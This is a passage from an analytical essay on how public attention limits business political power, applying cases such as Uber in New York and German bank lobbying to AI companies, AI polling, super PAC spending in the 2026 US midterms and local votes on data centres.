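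Eileen Keller (2018), in *Noisy business politics*, argues that German lobbyists won this concession by drawing more public attention to the issue. They first took the usual approach of presenting technical evidence to policymakers. That failed, according to an earlier version of the research, *Forging a new Mittelstand compromise* (2015), so they campaigned publicly. In Morgan and Ibsen's summary, the banks then convinced other businesses and trade unions that the rules would restrict credit to small firms, and politicians began to think a looser rule would win them votes.

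The argument was plausible partly because local institutions, mainly savings and cooperative banks, did much of the lending. They made almost 60% of German loans to small and medium-sized firms in 2009 and had been a source of stability during the crisis, according to Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung's *Basel III and SME Financing*. The foundation is close to the Social Democrats, so the banks' case appealed well beyond the business-friendly right. Germany's banking associations, representing about 1,700 banks, later commented jointly on the concession in GBIC's *Comments EBA Discussion Paper and Call for Evidence on SMEs*. Chambers of commerce also defended it in their *Response to discussion Paper and Call for Evidence on SMEs*, where they asked the EU to make the discount permanent and complained that its €1.5 million limit excluded many firms.

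Banks often gain influence by tying their interests to those of other companies that a rule would affect indirectly. Pagliari and Young's *Leveraged Interests* found financial firms doing this in several places. According to Keller, raising public attention is most likely to work when business can describe its demand in terms that people widely accept as legitimate. For example, people are more likely to accept a call for lending to local carpenters than a call to let banks hold less capital.

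The publicity probably made some difference to German politicians' demand for the concession. Schlake's *Die Basel III Implementierung in der EU* traces Germany's position to its companies' heavy reliance on bank loans, which could have led politicians to demand the concession anyway. But German companies relied on bank loans just as much while the technical lobbying was failing.

A bigger problem with using this case against Culpepper is that it's unclear how many voters noticed. Bringing in chambers of commerce and unions widens a conflict, as Schattschneider would expect the losing side to do, but it doesn't make capital requirements important to the average voter. The banks may have won by drawing somewhat more attention to an issue that had received very little.

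### Uber's passengers in New York

In July 2015 New York's city council was preparing to vote on a bill that would limit Uber's growth to 1% during a year-long traffic study, according to the Los Angeles Times' *New York City strikes Uber deal* (2015). Mayor Bill de Blasio supported the limit because of congestion in Manhattan.

On 16 July, Uber added a "de Blasio" tab to its app that showed how long people might wait for a car if the bill passed (Fortune, 2015). Television advertisements said the bill would destroy 10,000 jobs (Engadget's *New York City halts its plan to slow down Uber*, 2015). Uber also asked users to email the mayor and offered free rides to protests, Quartz reported. In a $3 million advertising campaign, the company accused de Blasio of serving the yellow taxi industry and ignoring minority passengers in the outer boroughs, who struggled to find taxis.

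Insurance Journal (2015) reports that on 21 July the council speaker, Melissa Mark-Viverito, called de Blasio in Rome to say that she had enough votes to pass the bill but was losing them. The next day the two sides met in an office across the street from City Hall, to avoid notice, and made a deal. The city dropped the limit during a four-month study, and Uber agreed to hand over ride data, improve access for disabled passengers and contribute to public transport. Taxi drivers jeered de Blasio at City Hall the following day.

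Public pressure gave Uber its bargaining power, but a private meeting settled the terms. The victory was also temporary, since New York froze most new ride-hailing licences in August 2018.

Culpepper and the MIT political scientist Kathleen Thelen call this kind of influence "platform power" in *Are We All Amazon Primed?* (2019). They argue that it differs from both lobbying and the threat to withdraw investment. Politicians hold back because they don't want to anger voters who rely on a service every day. A company must dominate its market to have this power, but dominance isn't enough. People depend on their electricity company too, yet they don't love it, and they want the state to stop it from overcharging them. Uber's users felt that the company had freed them from expensive and scarce taxis, so they were inclined to see regulators as the threat.

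Such companies should therefore be more willing than others to fight in public. They also need users who vote in the places that regulate them. Most Airbnb guests live outside the cities they visit, which helps explain why many city governments have restricted Airbnb more than Uber.

New York is imperfect evidence for the theory because Uber had other advantages. Governor Andrew Cuomo, who often clashed with de Blasio, welcomed the deal. Public Citizen, a campaign group critical of Uber, argues that the company had far more political power than its commercial and public-interest rivals. Nobody knows how many council members changed their minds because of passengers' emails.

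### When customers respond as citizens

Culpepper and Thelen expect the alliance between a platform and its users to break if users discover that the company's interests conflict with their own, as many Facebook users did after Cambridge Analytica. It can also break if events lead people to think as citizens about what is good for society, even if the service still suits them.

Uber faced this second problem in Denmark. Taxi companies suggested that Uber was cheap because its drivers evaded tax. The largest union, 3F, then paid for comic videos about "Poul Uberman", an Uber fan whose colleagues and mother-in-law show him how the service undermines the welfare state. The videos got more than 2.4 million views in a country of 5.7 million people, and Uber lost. Danes presumably liked cheap rides as much as New Yorkers did, but Thelen pointed out in a 2020 interview with Good Authority that consumers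 in countries like Denmark are often union members, and that American unions are weaker.

Facebook lost a similar fight in India, where it wanted to offer a free but restricted set of internet services. It spent $45 million on publicity, and Mark Zuckerberg asked in a newspaper article, "Who could possibly be against this?" Young professionals and technology workers responded with viral videos about equal treatment of websites. The telecoms regulator, which had to make the decision, complained that Facebook was turning the agency's consultation into a "crudely majoritarian and orchestrated opinion poll", and ruled against the company in February 2016.

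Culpepper and Thelen doubt that angry consumers can restrain platforms for long, because consumers have short memories. They expect courts and competition authorities to matter more, since these don't depend on users' approval.

### What separates the wins from the losses

| Campaign | Was business united? | Who would visibly lose from the rule | Result for business |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss inheritance tax, 2015 | Yes | Family firms and their workers | Won |
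| German banks' capital rules | Yes, with allies outside banking | Small firms that needed loans | Won a concession |
| Uber in New York, 2015 | No, taxi owners opposed Uber | Passengers and drivers | Won for three years |
| Uber in Denmark | No, taxi companies opposed Uber | Passengers | Lost |
| Facebook in India | One company acting for itself | People without internet access | Lost |
| Swiss executive pay, 2013 | Mostly, but few managers spoke up | Highly paid managers | Lost |

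In all three wins, business could point to a sympathetic group with something concrete to lose. That wasn't enough in Denmark or India, where opponents had an equally simple message about fairness. In Switzerland, the people who stood to lose were managers too highly paid to win public sympathy.

Unity among businesses seems to matter most when they are making a forecast. Swiss voters had to take employers' word for what the tax would do, so disagreement among employers would have weakened their case. New Yorkers could imagine a longer wait for a car without asking an expert, so it hardly mattered that taxi owners disagreed with Uber.

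All three winners were also resisting a new burden, which is usually easier than obtaining a new law. Economiesuisse had that advantage on executive pay and still lost. These six well-known cases suggest that business needs more than a large audience and a catchy slogan, but they can't show how much each condition matters.

### Which of these advantages AI companies have

Frontier AI companies and their executives have backed opposite sides in fights over safety laws, which makes a united, Swiss-style campaign difficult. Voters can't check a forecast that a law would drive AI research abroad, and the warning is much less persuasive if a competing developer says it can comply. The companies would have more reason to unite against something that threatened all of them, such as a ban on training more capable models.

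AI companies could present several sympathetic groups as victims of regulation, including start-ups, small businesses that use AI, and patients waiting for new medicines. But start-ups are unconvincing victims of a law that covers only the largest developers. Warnings about job losses would also be awkward coming from companies whose products many people expect to replace workers. Their opponents can point to those workers, or to parents worried about what chatbots tell their children. The companies have simple messages, such as the danger of falling behind China, but it is just as simple to argue that a dangerous product should be tested before it goes on sale.

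AI companies' most obvious advantage is their customers. More than a billion people use AI, and the companies can reach them directly through their phones, as Uber did. An AI company could do more than add a tab to an app, because its chatbot can argue the company's case to each user individually. That would be risky, because a chatbot that lobbied for its maker might prompt users to respond as citizens rather than as customers.

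Customers are also likely to defend a service only against rules they would notice. A limit on Uber's cars meant longer waits. A requirement to test a new AI model for dangerous abilities might delay its release by a few weeks, but people could keep using the old one. Culpepper and Thelen accept that consumers may welcome rules that don't effectively shut down a platform. Platform power should therefore protect AI companies much better against rules that ban their services, strictly limit their use or greatly raise their prices than against testing and reporting requirements.

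Using a product is also different from trusting the company that makes it. Culpepper and Thelen developed their argument when technology was the most trusted industry in a large international survey. In 2018, 74% of respondents trusted technology companies to do what is right, and no other industry scored above 62%. In an American survey that year, 56% wanted technology companies to restrict false information online, while 39% wanted the government to do it. Polls on AI now show widespread distrust. If people come to depend on AI without trusting the companies that sell it, they may want the state to keep those companies under control, as the electricity supplier's customers do.

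## How much voters care about AI

In late September 2026, 74% of American adults had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Legislators have a reason to regulate the companies because of this distrust only if they expect it to affect how people vote.

Reports on AI polls often mix up three questions: whether people worry about AI, whether they want the government to regulate it, and whether it affects their vote. Only the third measures salience in Culpepper's sense. For example, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported that more than half of US voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI, but a voter can hold that view and still choose a candidate based entirely on petrol prices.

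### Most people are worried and want rules

In the Quinnipiac poll, 38% of Americans were very concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and another 35% were somewhat concerned. More people worried about humans using AI to harm humanity (52%) than about autonomous AI agents doing so (33%). In a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

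Both polls followed a spate of alarming news. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) said in mid-September that fears had "burst into the open" after warnings about what the technology might do. But the news can't explain all of the pessimism, because answers to another Quinnipiac question had changed little since March. In September, 53% said AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives, and 34% said it would do more good.

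Support for regulation is even broader. Quinnipiac found that 86% of adults would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", while 9% opposed this. When it offered four options on the pace of development, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down.

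The 86% figure probably overstates how many people would still support safety standards after a hard campaign against them. The question mentioned one drawback, slower development, but not the arguments that companies would use, such as lost jobs or China taking the lead. Support for California's food labelling measure fell from about 60% to just under half after seed and food companies campaigned against it. AI companies might find it harder to reduce support this way, because their favourite arguments are less popular to begin with. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, compared with about half for promoting innovation and slightly fewer for competing with China.

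### Far fewer vote on it

AI ranked well below the main issues before the midterm elections of 3 November. From 8 to 12 October, AP-NORC asked 1,119 adults which issues were most important to their vote. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports that 85% named the economy, 84% the cost of living, 69% health care, 64% the war with Iran and 35% AI.

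Even 35% is a generous measure of how much voters care about AI. The five figures add up to 337%, so the average person counted more than three issues among the most important and could include AI without leaving anything else out. In July, Pew Research Center (2026) asked registered voters for the *one* issue they would most like to hear candidates for Congress discuss, and all economic answers together got 29%. If AI's share shrank in the same proportion as the economy's, it would fall from 35% to about 12%. It would probably fall further, since people seldom give the fifth most common concern as their only answer. This is a rough estimate, because the two surveys were three months apart and asked about different things.

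The top issues were in a similar order in other polls. The economy, health care and the Iran war were the top issues in Gallup's October survey, according to Saad (2026), in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*. Kiley, Shepard and colleagues (2026), in *With Americans in a Sour Mood, Democratic Voters Are More Engaged*, found that 84% of the 3,917 registered voters surveyed for Pew between 28 September and 4 October called the economy very important to their vote, while 73% said the same of the future of democracy and 57% of foreign policy. About eight in ten voters wanted lower living costs to be one of the next Congress's highest priorities and about seven in ten wanted an end to the war, according to Sanders and Catalini (2026), in *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran*.

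These figures suggest that public opinion on AI fits V. O. Key's idea of latent opinion, as Culpepper argued in his 2026 interviews. If 86% of adults support independent safety standards and only 35% count AI among their most important issues, at least 51% support the standards without ranking AI that highly. Politicians can disappoint most of those people at little risk, unless an event makes them care more about AI.

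The other 35% could still matter. In the earlier illustration of a legislator's choice, business support was worth 1.5% of the vote. If 35% of voters noticed the legislator siding with AI companies, only about 4.3% of them would have to switch their votes to cancel that benefit. But someone who cares about AI might not notice a committee vote on how companies test their models. If only a tenth of the 35% noticed, about 43% of those who did would have to switch.

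Legislators' beliefs about voters also matter, and in April their advisers did not expect AI to be a major issue in the midterms. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), a survey of senior congressional staff, asked which issues would be most important to Americans in those elections. When they chose three, 93% included inflation and the cost of living, and 6% included AI and data centres. Democratic and Republican staff gave almost the same answers on AI. The staff may have been right about voters at the time, but if they underestimated public concern, companies would have kept the advantages of quiet politics until the staff realised their mistake.

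Voters who care about AI also need to know which candidate to support. A New York Times/Siena poll in September found that 42% trusted Republicans more on AI and 40% trusted Democrats more, a difference within the margin of error. Ortutay and Sanders report that few Americans in the AP-NORC poll on AI thought either major party had an advantage in handling it. President Trump opposed slowing AI down, and 67% of adults disapproved of how he handled it. But Rothschild describes other Republicans as more cautious and Democrats as lacking a common position. If voters can't tell the parties apart on AI, they have no obvious way to punish the one that sides with AI companies.

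### Data centres, jobs and dangerous models

Public opinion on AI covers several issues, and different parts of government set the rules for each. A town may decide whether to allow a data centre, a large building full of the computers that AI runs on. States, Congress or federal agencies decide whether companies must test new models for dangerous abilities. Public anger about one of these issues may do little to change the rules on the other.

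Data centres are the AI issue most clearly connected to votes. Gallup found that 30% of registered voters rated data-centre construction extremely important to their vote for Congress, compared with 47% for the situation in Iran. In the Pew survey, 61% of voters said they disliked elected officials who support building data centres in their area, and 8% said they liked them. Dislike was more common among Democratic voters (75%), but Republican voters were also more likely to dislike such officials than to like them, by 44% to 14%.

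Gallup's 30% for data centres and AP-NORC's 35% for AI in general come from different questions, so the gap between them means little. A crude way to compare them is to measure each against the same poll's figure for the Iran war. The data centre figure was 64% of the Iran figure in the Gallup poll, and the AI figure was 55% of the Iran figure in the AP-NORC poll. This suggests that voters cared about data centres at least as much as about AI in general.

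People dislike data centres more when they imagine living near one. The *National Pre-election Study* (2026), which surveyed 3,915 likely voters from 27 to 30 October, found that 52% thought new data centres were bad for the country and 26% thought they were good. When Quinnipiac asked about an AI data centre in people's own community, 72% were opposed. EconoTimes quotes Tamilla Triantoro, a Quinnipiac professor of business analytics, as saying that AI faces a test of public acceptance "when it acquires a physical address." In Culpepper and Lee's terms, a data centre is an easy issue, because residents can have a gut reaction to a large building and a higher electricity bill without understanding how a language model works.

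PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) describes a poll in which Americans had also become more worried about AI's environmental impact over the previous year. This worry may have helped make data centres an election issue, though local campaigns against data centres could also have caused the worry.

At least as many people worry about jobs. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026), AP-NORC's summary of its poll, reports that eight in ten adults wanted the government to prioritise protecting US workers, about as many as wanted it to keep AI under human control. One of them, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that he could picture self-driving trucks running on his motorway day and night.

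Issue rankings may miss this kind of concern. A driver who expects to lose his job to AI might tell a pollster that his main issue is the economy, and a family whose electricity bill rises because of a data centre might say the cost of living. The 35% could therefore be an underestimate of how many votes AI affects. But those voters may want help with bills or retraining, and a politician could offer both without regulating how companies develop AI.

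The safety of the most advanced models is probably the AI issue with the widest gap between how much people worry and how much it affects their votes. The 73% in the Quinnipiac poll were answering a question about whether future systems could threaten human survival. In the 2009 experiment by Yeager and colleagues, asking about future dangers to the world also sharply raised concern about the environment. People may sincerely fear a catastrophe without expecting their member of Congress to affect its likelihood. The 38% who are very concerned could include an issue public that would vote on AI safety alone, but a question about worry can't measure its size.

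A legislator could therefore satisfy many voters by opposing a local data centre, then vote for weak rules on testing models. Companies would lose computing power that they need and badly want. But the part of AI policy most relevant to catastrophic risk could get fairly little public attention while AI was constantly in the news.

### Public concern came before political attention

The public was pessimistic about AI before politicians took much interest in it. In surveys in late 2024, most people in the United States, Germany and Italy expected AI to destroy jobs. But leading politicians in the three countries hardly mentioned AI in their Facebook posts between 2020 and 2025, and the main parties hardly mentioned it in their latest election programmes. Both findings come from *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026).

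The change in salience since 2023 is harder to measure, because few polls from that time asked whether AI affected people's votes. The 6% of congressional staff in April 2026 and the 35% of adults in October don't form a trend, since the staff were guessing what others cared about and could choose only three issues. But by the autumn, data centres had become prominent in major races and the president was arguing publicly about AI safety. Attention to AI had clearly risen from a low level, while answers to Quinnipiac's question about harm and good had barely changed in six months. This is roughly what Culpepper and Lee's theory predicts when an issue turns from latent to active.

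### An experiment on political messages about AI

Battiston and colleagues wanted to know why politicians had ignored a subject that worried so many voters. They ran an experiment to test whether political messages about AI would rouse people. They registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick a favourable analysis afterwards. Between 10 October and 4 November 2024 they surveyed 11,418 adults: 3,979 in the United States, 3,701 in Germany and 3,738 in Italy.

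Participants first answered questions about what they knew and believed about AI. In the control group, 24% knew that language models such as ChatGPT work by prediction, and 66% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. The researchers then randomly assigned people to read one of three statements by a fictitious politician, or none.

- The optimistic statement said that automation and AI would raise productivity and create jobs, and promised policies to promote them.
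- The pessimistic statement said that they would destroy jobs and worsen working conditions, and promised to protect workers.
- The balanced statement called the future uncertain, described both possibilities, and promised to promote the technology and protect workers.

Readers had to answer questions about the statement correctly before they could continue. They then said whether politicians should intervene on automation and AI, and chose the policies they favoured. Finally, they could support one of three Change.org petitions, each matching one of the three statements, or none. At the end of the survey they got a link to the real petition.

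Among those who read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene and 45% were willing to sign a petition. The table shows how each statement changed these shares, in percentage points.

| Statement | Readers | Wanted politicians to intervene | Willing to sign any petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 2,773 | −2.6 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | 2,691 | +4.0 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | 2,650 | +6.7 | +0.8 (not significant) |

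Surprisingly, the balanced statement made people more likely to want government action but less likely to sign a petition. It mainly reduced support for the optimistic petition, while the optimistic statement mainly reduced support for the pessimistic one. The drop in willingness to sign came from people who had no clear opinion about AI beforehand. Perhaps hearing that AI's effects were uncertain, or good, gave them a reason not to get involved.

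Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicising AI reduces mobilisation, and that this helps explain why politicians hesitated to raise the subject. Populist parties gain little from an issue when political messages about it push people towards the middle, and other parties don't yet know which voters AI will help or hurt.

The conclusion is broader than the results. A campaigner for stricter rules would use something like the pessimistic statement, which raised demand for intervention without significantly changing willingness to sign. The two messages that made people less willing to sign are closer to what an AI company might say. If the result holds, companies could weaken campaigns against them by describing AI's effects as mixed and uncertain, without persuading anyone to oppose regulation. But the effect was small, and when the researchers analysed each country separately, it was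 statistically significant only in the United States.

Willingness to sign a petition is also a weak measure of political action. About 43% of all participants said they would sign, but only about 3% did. The researchers could not match the real signatures to the statements people had read, so they can't tell whether any message changed what people did. Of the real signatures, 52% were for the balanced petition, 36% for the pessimistic one and 12% for the optimistic one.

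When the researchers surveyed 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, those who had read different messages no longer differed in the policies they wanted. A company or campaigner would have to keep repeating a message for its effect on policy views to last.

The experiment is a weaker guide to AI politics now because of events since 2024. Participants read statements about jobs and the economy, which did not mention local data centres or models that escape human control. They read them before executives of leading AI companies called for a slowdown and before AI became a subject of the midterm campaigns. The fall in willingness to sign came from people without a clear opinion, so the same messages might have less effect today if more people have made up their minds. Politicians have since begun to talk about AI, even though the study gives a plausible reason for their silence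 in 2024.

Battiston and colleagues' experiment also tested speeches, and voters may react more strongly to events. In Culpepper and colleagues' experiment, an article about Facebook's misuse of personal data made readers care more about regulating technology companies. That article described a named company doing something wrong, while the politician in Battiston and colleagues' experiment made a forecast. A story about an AI company hiding a dangerous failure would be much more like the Facebook article.

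Research on jobs gives mixed evidence of a coming backlash. Battiston and colleagues cite work on Americans and Canadians, including *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI* by Sophie Borwein and colleagues, which found that people's political preferences correlated with their beliefs about how AI would affect jobs. But people may adopt the beliefs of politicians they already like. Another study by Borwein's group found that promises to protect workers won candidates less support when the threat was automation or AI than when it was offshoring.

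Seeing the threat firsthand may have more effect. Massimo Anelli and colleagues showed workers videos of a language model doing the most frequent core task of their own occupation. The videos changed workers' support for regulating AI and taxing automation, but not for ordinary redistribution. As more people see AI do their own work, they may form opinions about how to regulate it without a politician or scandal prompting them.

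## AI money and AI issues in the 2026 US elections

AI ranked well below the cost of living among voters' concerns in 2026, but the AI industry spent heavily on the midterm elections. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, a figure from the writer Molly White's tracker of technology money. A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. If public attention limits business power, this kind of spending should achieve less, or backfire, once voters start to care about AI.

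### Two networks that wanted different laws

Most of the money came from two networks, each with one arm for Republicans and another for Democrats. Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with about $100 million. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna were also among the biggest donors. The network wants light regulation and preemption, meaning a single set of national AI rules that overrides state laws. The industry argues that 50 different sets of rules would slow development and help China (Stan, 2026, *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*).

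*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) traces the strategy to Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2024 elections, opposing candidates who wanted stricter rules and supporting friendly candidates in both parties. If this works, it affects many more legislators than it targets, because the others see what happened and avoid the subject.

Public First, which wants stronger AI safeguards, launched months later to counter Leading the Future. It has significant backing from Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million. Anthropic also gave millions of dollars to a nonprofit associated with the network, on the condition that none of the money be spent on elections. Even so, the gift may have freed other donors' money for campaigning.

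Because AI companies were on both sides, the elections can show at most whether public attention weakened the companies and investors that wanted fewer rules.

### The fight over Alex Bores

Alex Bores, a Democratic member of the New York State Assembly, co-wrote the RAISE Act, a state law on frontier AI safety. In 2026 he ran for Congress in New York's 12th District, in Manhattan. *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) reports that his legislation angered Leading the Future, which paid for advertisements against him. Bores warned that the spending would deter other legislators from regulating AI, and he became nationally known as an underdog fighting technology money. Groups partly funded by Anthropic then spent even more to support him. Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire and Anthropic investor, pledged another $3.5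 million.

Bores came second in the Democratic primary on 23 June, behind Micah Lasher, another Assembly member, who also campaigned on AI safety.

Reports of how much the two sides spent range from about $21 million to $27 million. The $27 million figure is from the headline of *Ο πόλεμος μεσολάβησης των 27 εκατομμυρίων δολαρίων για τον Άλεξ Μπόρες*, a Greek article that hashmag.gr published the day after the vote. The article called the result a draw.

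| | Supporting Bores | Opposing Bores | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues, six days before the vote | over $10 million, plus Larsen's pledge of $3.5 million | $7.6 million | about $21 million with the pledge |
| Sledge, from federal records | – | – | $21.3 million |
| Stan, after the general election | about $15 million | over $8.1 million | about $23 million |
| hashmag.gr | – | – | $27 million |

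These figures are closer than they look. The first leaves out the last days of the campaign. The $27 million may be Stan's total plus Larsen's pledge, which comes to $26.6 million. Sledge and Stan both counted spending by the two networks, but they may have included different committees. In every count that lists the two sides separately, Bores's supporters spent more, and in Stan's they spent almost twice as much.

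Leading the Future wanted Bores to lose, and he did, but that doesn't show its money defeated him. He had more money behind him than against him, and voters who wanted stricter AI rules could choose Lasher instead. The campaign also involved issues other than AI. Bores had once worked for the data company Palantir, and Brown and colleagues describe this as another source of tension. He said he left because of its work on immigration enforcement. A super PAC that wants to punish a legislator for an AI law can advertise about whatever issue will hurt the legislator most, so the votes it wins are not necessarily votes against the law.

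The spending also gave AI publicity. Bores said that it "really served to elevate the issue of AI" (Bot Mutiny, *Leading the Future AI Super PAC*, 2026). Days before the vote, Nichols described a brutal battle over how technology would change work and society in an article for The Nation (*How a New York Primary Wound Up at the Center*, 2026). But such coverage mostly reaches people who already follow politics.

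### A retreat to safe seats

Sledge found that the two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, 42% of it on the fight over Bores. They then largely avoided the contests that would decide control of Congress. By late October, only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and had just over $20 million left at the end.

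Some of its spending was hard to follow. Bot Mutiny reports that the network sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and a watchdog alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules.

Campaign finance and industry observers told Sledge that the super PACs had realised how unpopular AI had become. Rick Claypool of the campaign group Public Citizen said the companies "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. We would expect this from Culpepper's argument, because a candidate gains little from an industry's advertisements if voters dislike the industry and know who paid.

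But donors also have reason to support candidates in safe seats, who are certain to win, will vote on AI laws for years, and may remember who helped them. Supporting such candidates is closer to lobbying than to campaigning, so Leading the Future may have been moving its money from noisy politics to quiet politics.

The main exception was South Carolina's Senate race. Two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican, Darline Graham. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. The $4.8 million was about 6% of the $79 million total, more than the share Sledge reported for all contested general election races, so the PACs probably spent some of it in the last days of the campaign.

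### Why win rates mislead

A super PAC can achieve a high win rate by supporting candidates who were going to win anyway. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, illustrates this with Fairshake, whose spokesman said it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races. White's own count of 92 races separates the easy ones from the hard ones.

| Type of race | Races | Fairshake's side won |
|---|---|---|
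| Its candidate was the clear or likely favourite | 74 | 74 (100%) |
| Competitive | 18 | 10 (56%) |
| All | 92 | 84 (91%) |

About half of the $154.5 million that Fairshake spent backed losers, because the competitive races were much more expensive.

The same gap appears when White combines crypto and AI super PACs in *Election results*. By White's count, they achieved their goal in the primaries for 80 of 88 seats, or 91%, but 28% of the $133.8 million they spent on those primaries backed the losing side. White concludes that in the midterms as a whole, both industries won the races they were always going to win, while most of their money in competitive races backed losing candidates.

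Looking only at competitive races is fairer, but it still doesn't measure the effect of the money, because groups may spend most where their side is at risk of losing, as with ballot measures.

### The swing to the Democrats

Democrats won control of Congress. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, attributes some of their victories partly to anger over data centres. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts".

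But the Republicans whom Public First supported also did badly. According to a Fortune tally of the closest races, cited by Stan, most Republicans supported by either network lost. If voters were punishing candidates for their links to opponents of regulation, Public First's Republicans should have been spared. A national swing against the president's party is a simpler explanation for both sets of defeats. It would also explain why Fairshake, which represents a different industry, lost three of its four competitive general election races, since all three losing candidates were Republicans.

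Polls before the election also suggest that AI was a minor cause of the swing. Many more voters named the economy than AI as important to their vote, and they trusted the two parties about equally on AI. Data centres may have mattered more in some races. Andrews evidently thought they would hurt Graham, and they might help explain why a Democrat won in a state as conservative as South Carolina.

To separate the two causes, a researcher could compare Republicans who had AI money with Republicans in similar seats who didn't. If Graham did five points worse than the national swing implied, data centres might be part of the reason, but if she did no worse, her donors probably made little difference. The same comparison would help to test the argument in *Big Tech's Millions Backfired in the Midterms* (In These Times), since candidates can lose even if the spending helps them.

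### Data centres on local ballots

Local votes on data centres are better evidence of a backlash, because a ballot question has no party label. CNBC counted 41 local measures in 10 states on 3 November, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Voters sided against data centres in 40 of them. The industry's only victory was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Mahoney's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026).

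Other counts differ. Times Republican's *Voters across the country reject data centers* (2026) reports that 33 restrictions had passed or were leading late on election night, while Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* puts the number of measures at 45. The count depends partly on what is included. Redbud Consulting's tracker, *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), covers bans, limits on electricity use, zoning votes on particular sites, agreements with developers and advisory questions, so a defeat for the industry did not always mean a ban.

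Forty wins out of 41 is still remarkable, since many citizen groups' initiatives failed in Elisabeth Gerber's study of California. In some of the data centre votes, the question was whether to approve a site, so voters' usual caution about change may have worked against the industry. Campaigners could also choose where to force a vote, so these towns were probably more hostile to data centres than most.

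*Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) mentions energy bills, land use and local control as residents' reasons, and Mahoney adds pollution. These reasons had little to do with what AI models can do. A developer who loses one of these votes may also be able to build elsewhere.

The results fit Culpepper's claim because companies lost on a subject that many voters cared about and could easily understand. They would be stronger evidence if the same towns had approved similar projects before residents paid attention. Without that comparison, the votes show that data centres were unpopular in these places, but not how far public attention changed the outcome.

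### California's proposals on children and AI

California nearly had an AI measure on its ballot too. In 2025 Common Sense Media, which campaigns for children's safety online, co-sponsored a bill to protect children who use chatbots. Lobbyists for OpenAI and other technology groups opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*.

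Common Sense Media and OpenAI then proposed rival ballot measures. OpenAI's largely repeated existing law, CalMatters (2026) reports, while Common Sense Media's included new bans on what AI systems children could use. Under both proposals, if voters approved both measures, only the one with more "yes" votes would take effect. OpenAI could therefore defeat the stricter measure without persuading anybody to vote against it. For example, if 60% of voters approved Common Sense Media's measure and 65% approved OpenAI's, only OpenAI's would become law.

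On 9 January 2026, OpenAI and Common Sense Media announced a joint California ballot measure, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. It would have required developers to restrict what their chatbots showed to minors and submit to independent safety audits, according to Ballotpedia's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media announce joint California ballot initiative*. In exchange, Common Sense Media gave up private lawsuits and accepted enforcement by the state attorney general, according to Axios' *OpenAI and kids' safety advocates team up on California ballot measure* (2026).

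Changing the measure would have taken a two-thirds vote of the legislature, LAist reports, and critics worried that this would make it hard to strengthen later. Alastair Mactaggart had used restrictions on amendments to protect strong privacy rules, but a company that helps write a ballot measure can also use them to protect weak rules.

The measure never reached voters. On 12 February the advocacy groups Encode AI and Fairplay welcomed OpenAI's decision to drop it and said that industry could not write its own rules for protecting children (Fairplay, 2026).

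The fight moved back to the legislature, and on 10 September Newsom signed Adam's Law. It is named after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after consulting ChatGPT. The law limits how long minors can use chatbots and requires companies to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). Companies can also be liable if they fail to take reasonable measures against several kinds of harm. If families can enforce this in court, the advocates regained something they conceded in January.

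OpenAI supported Adam's Law, California's new chatbot law, although a year earlier it had wanted to stop states from regulating AI (Forlini, 2026, *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift*). This time it negotiated with the bill's authors, as did Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon. Anthropic avoided having to comply because it doesn't allow users under 18.

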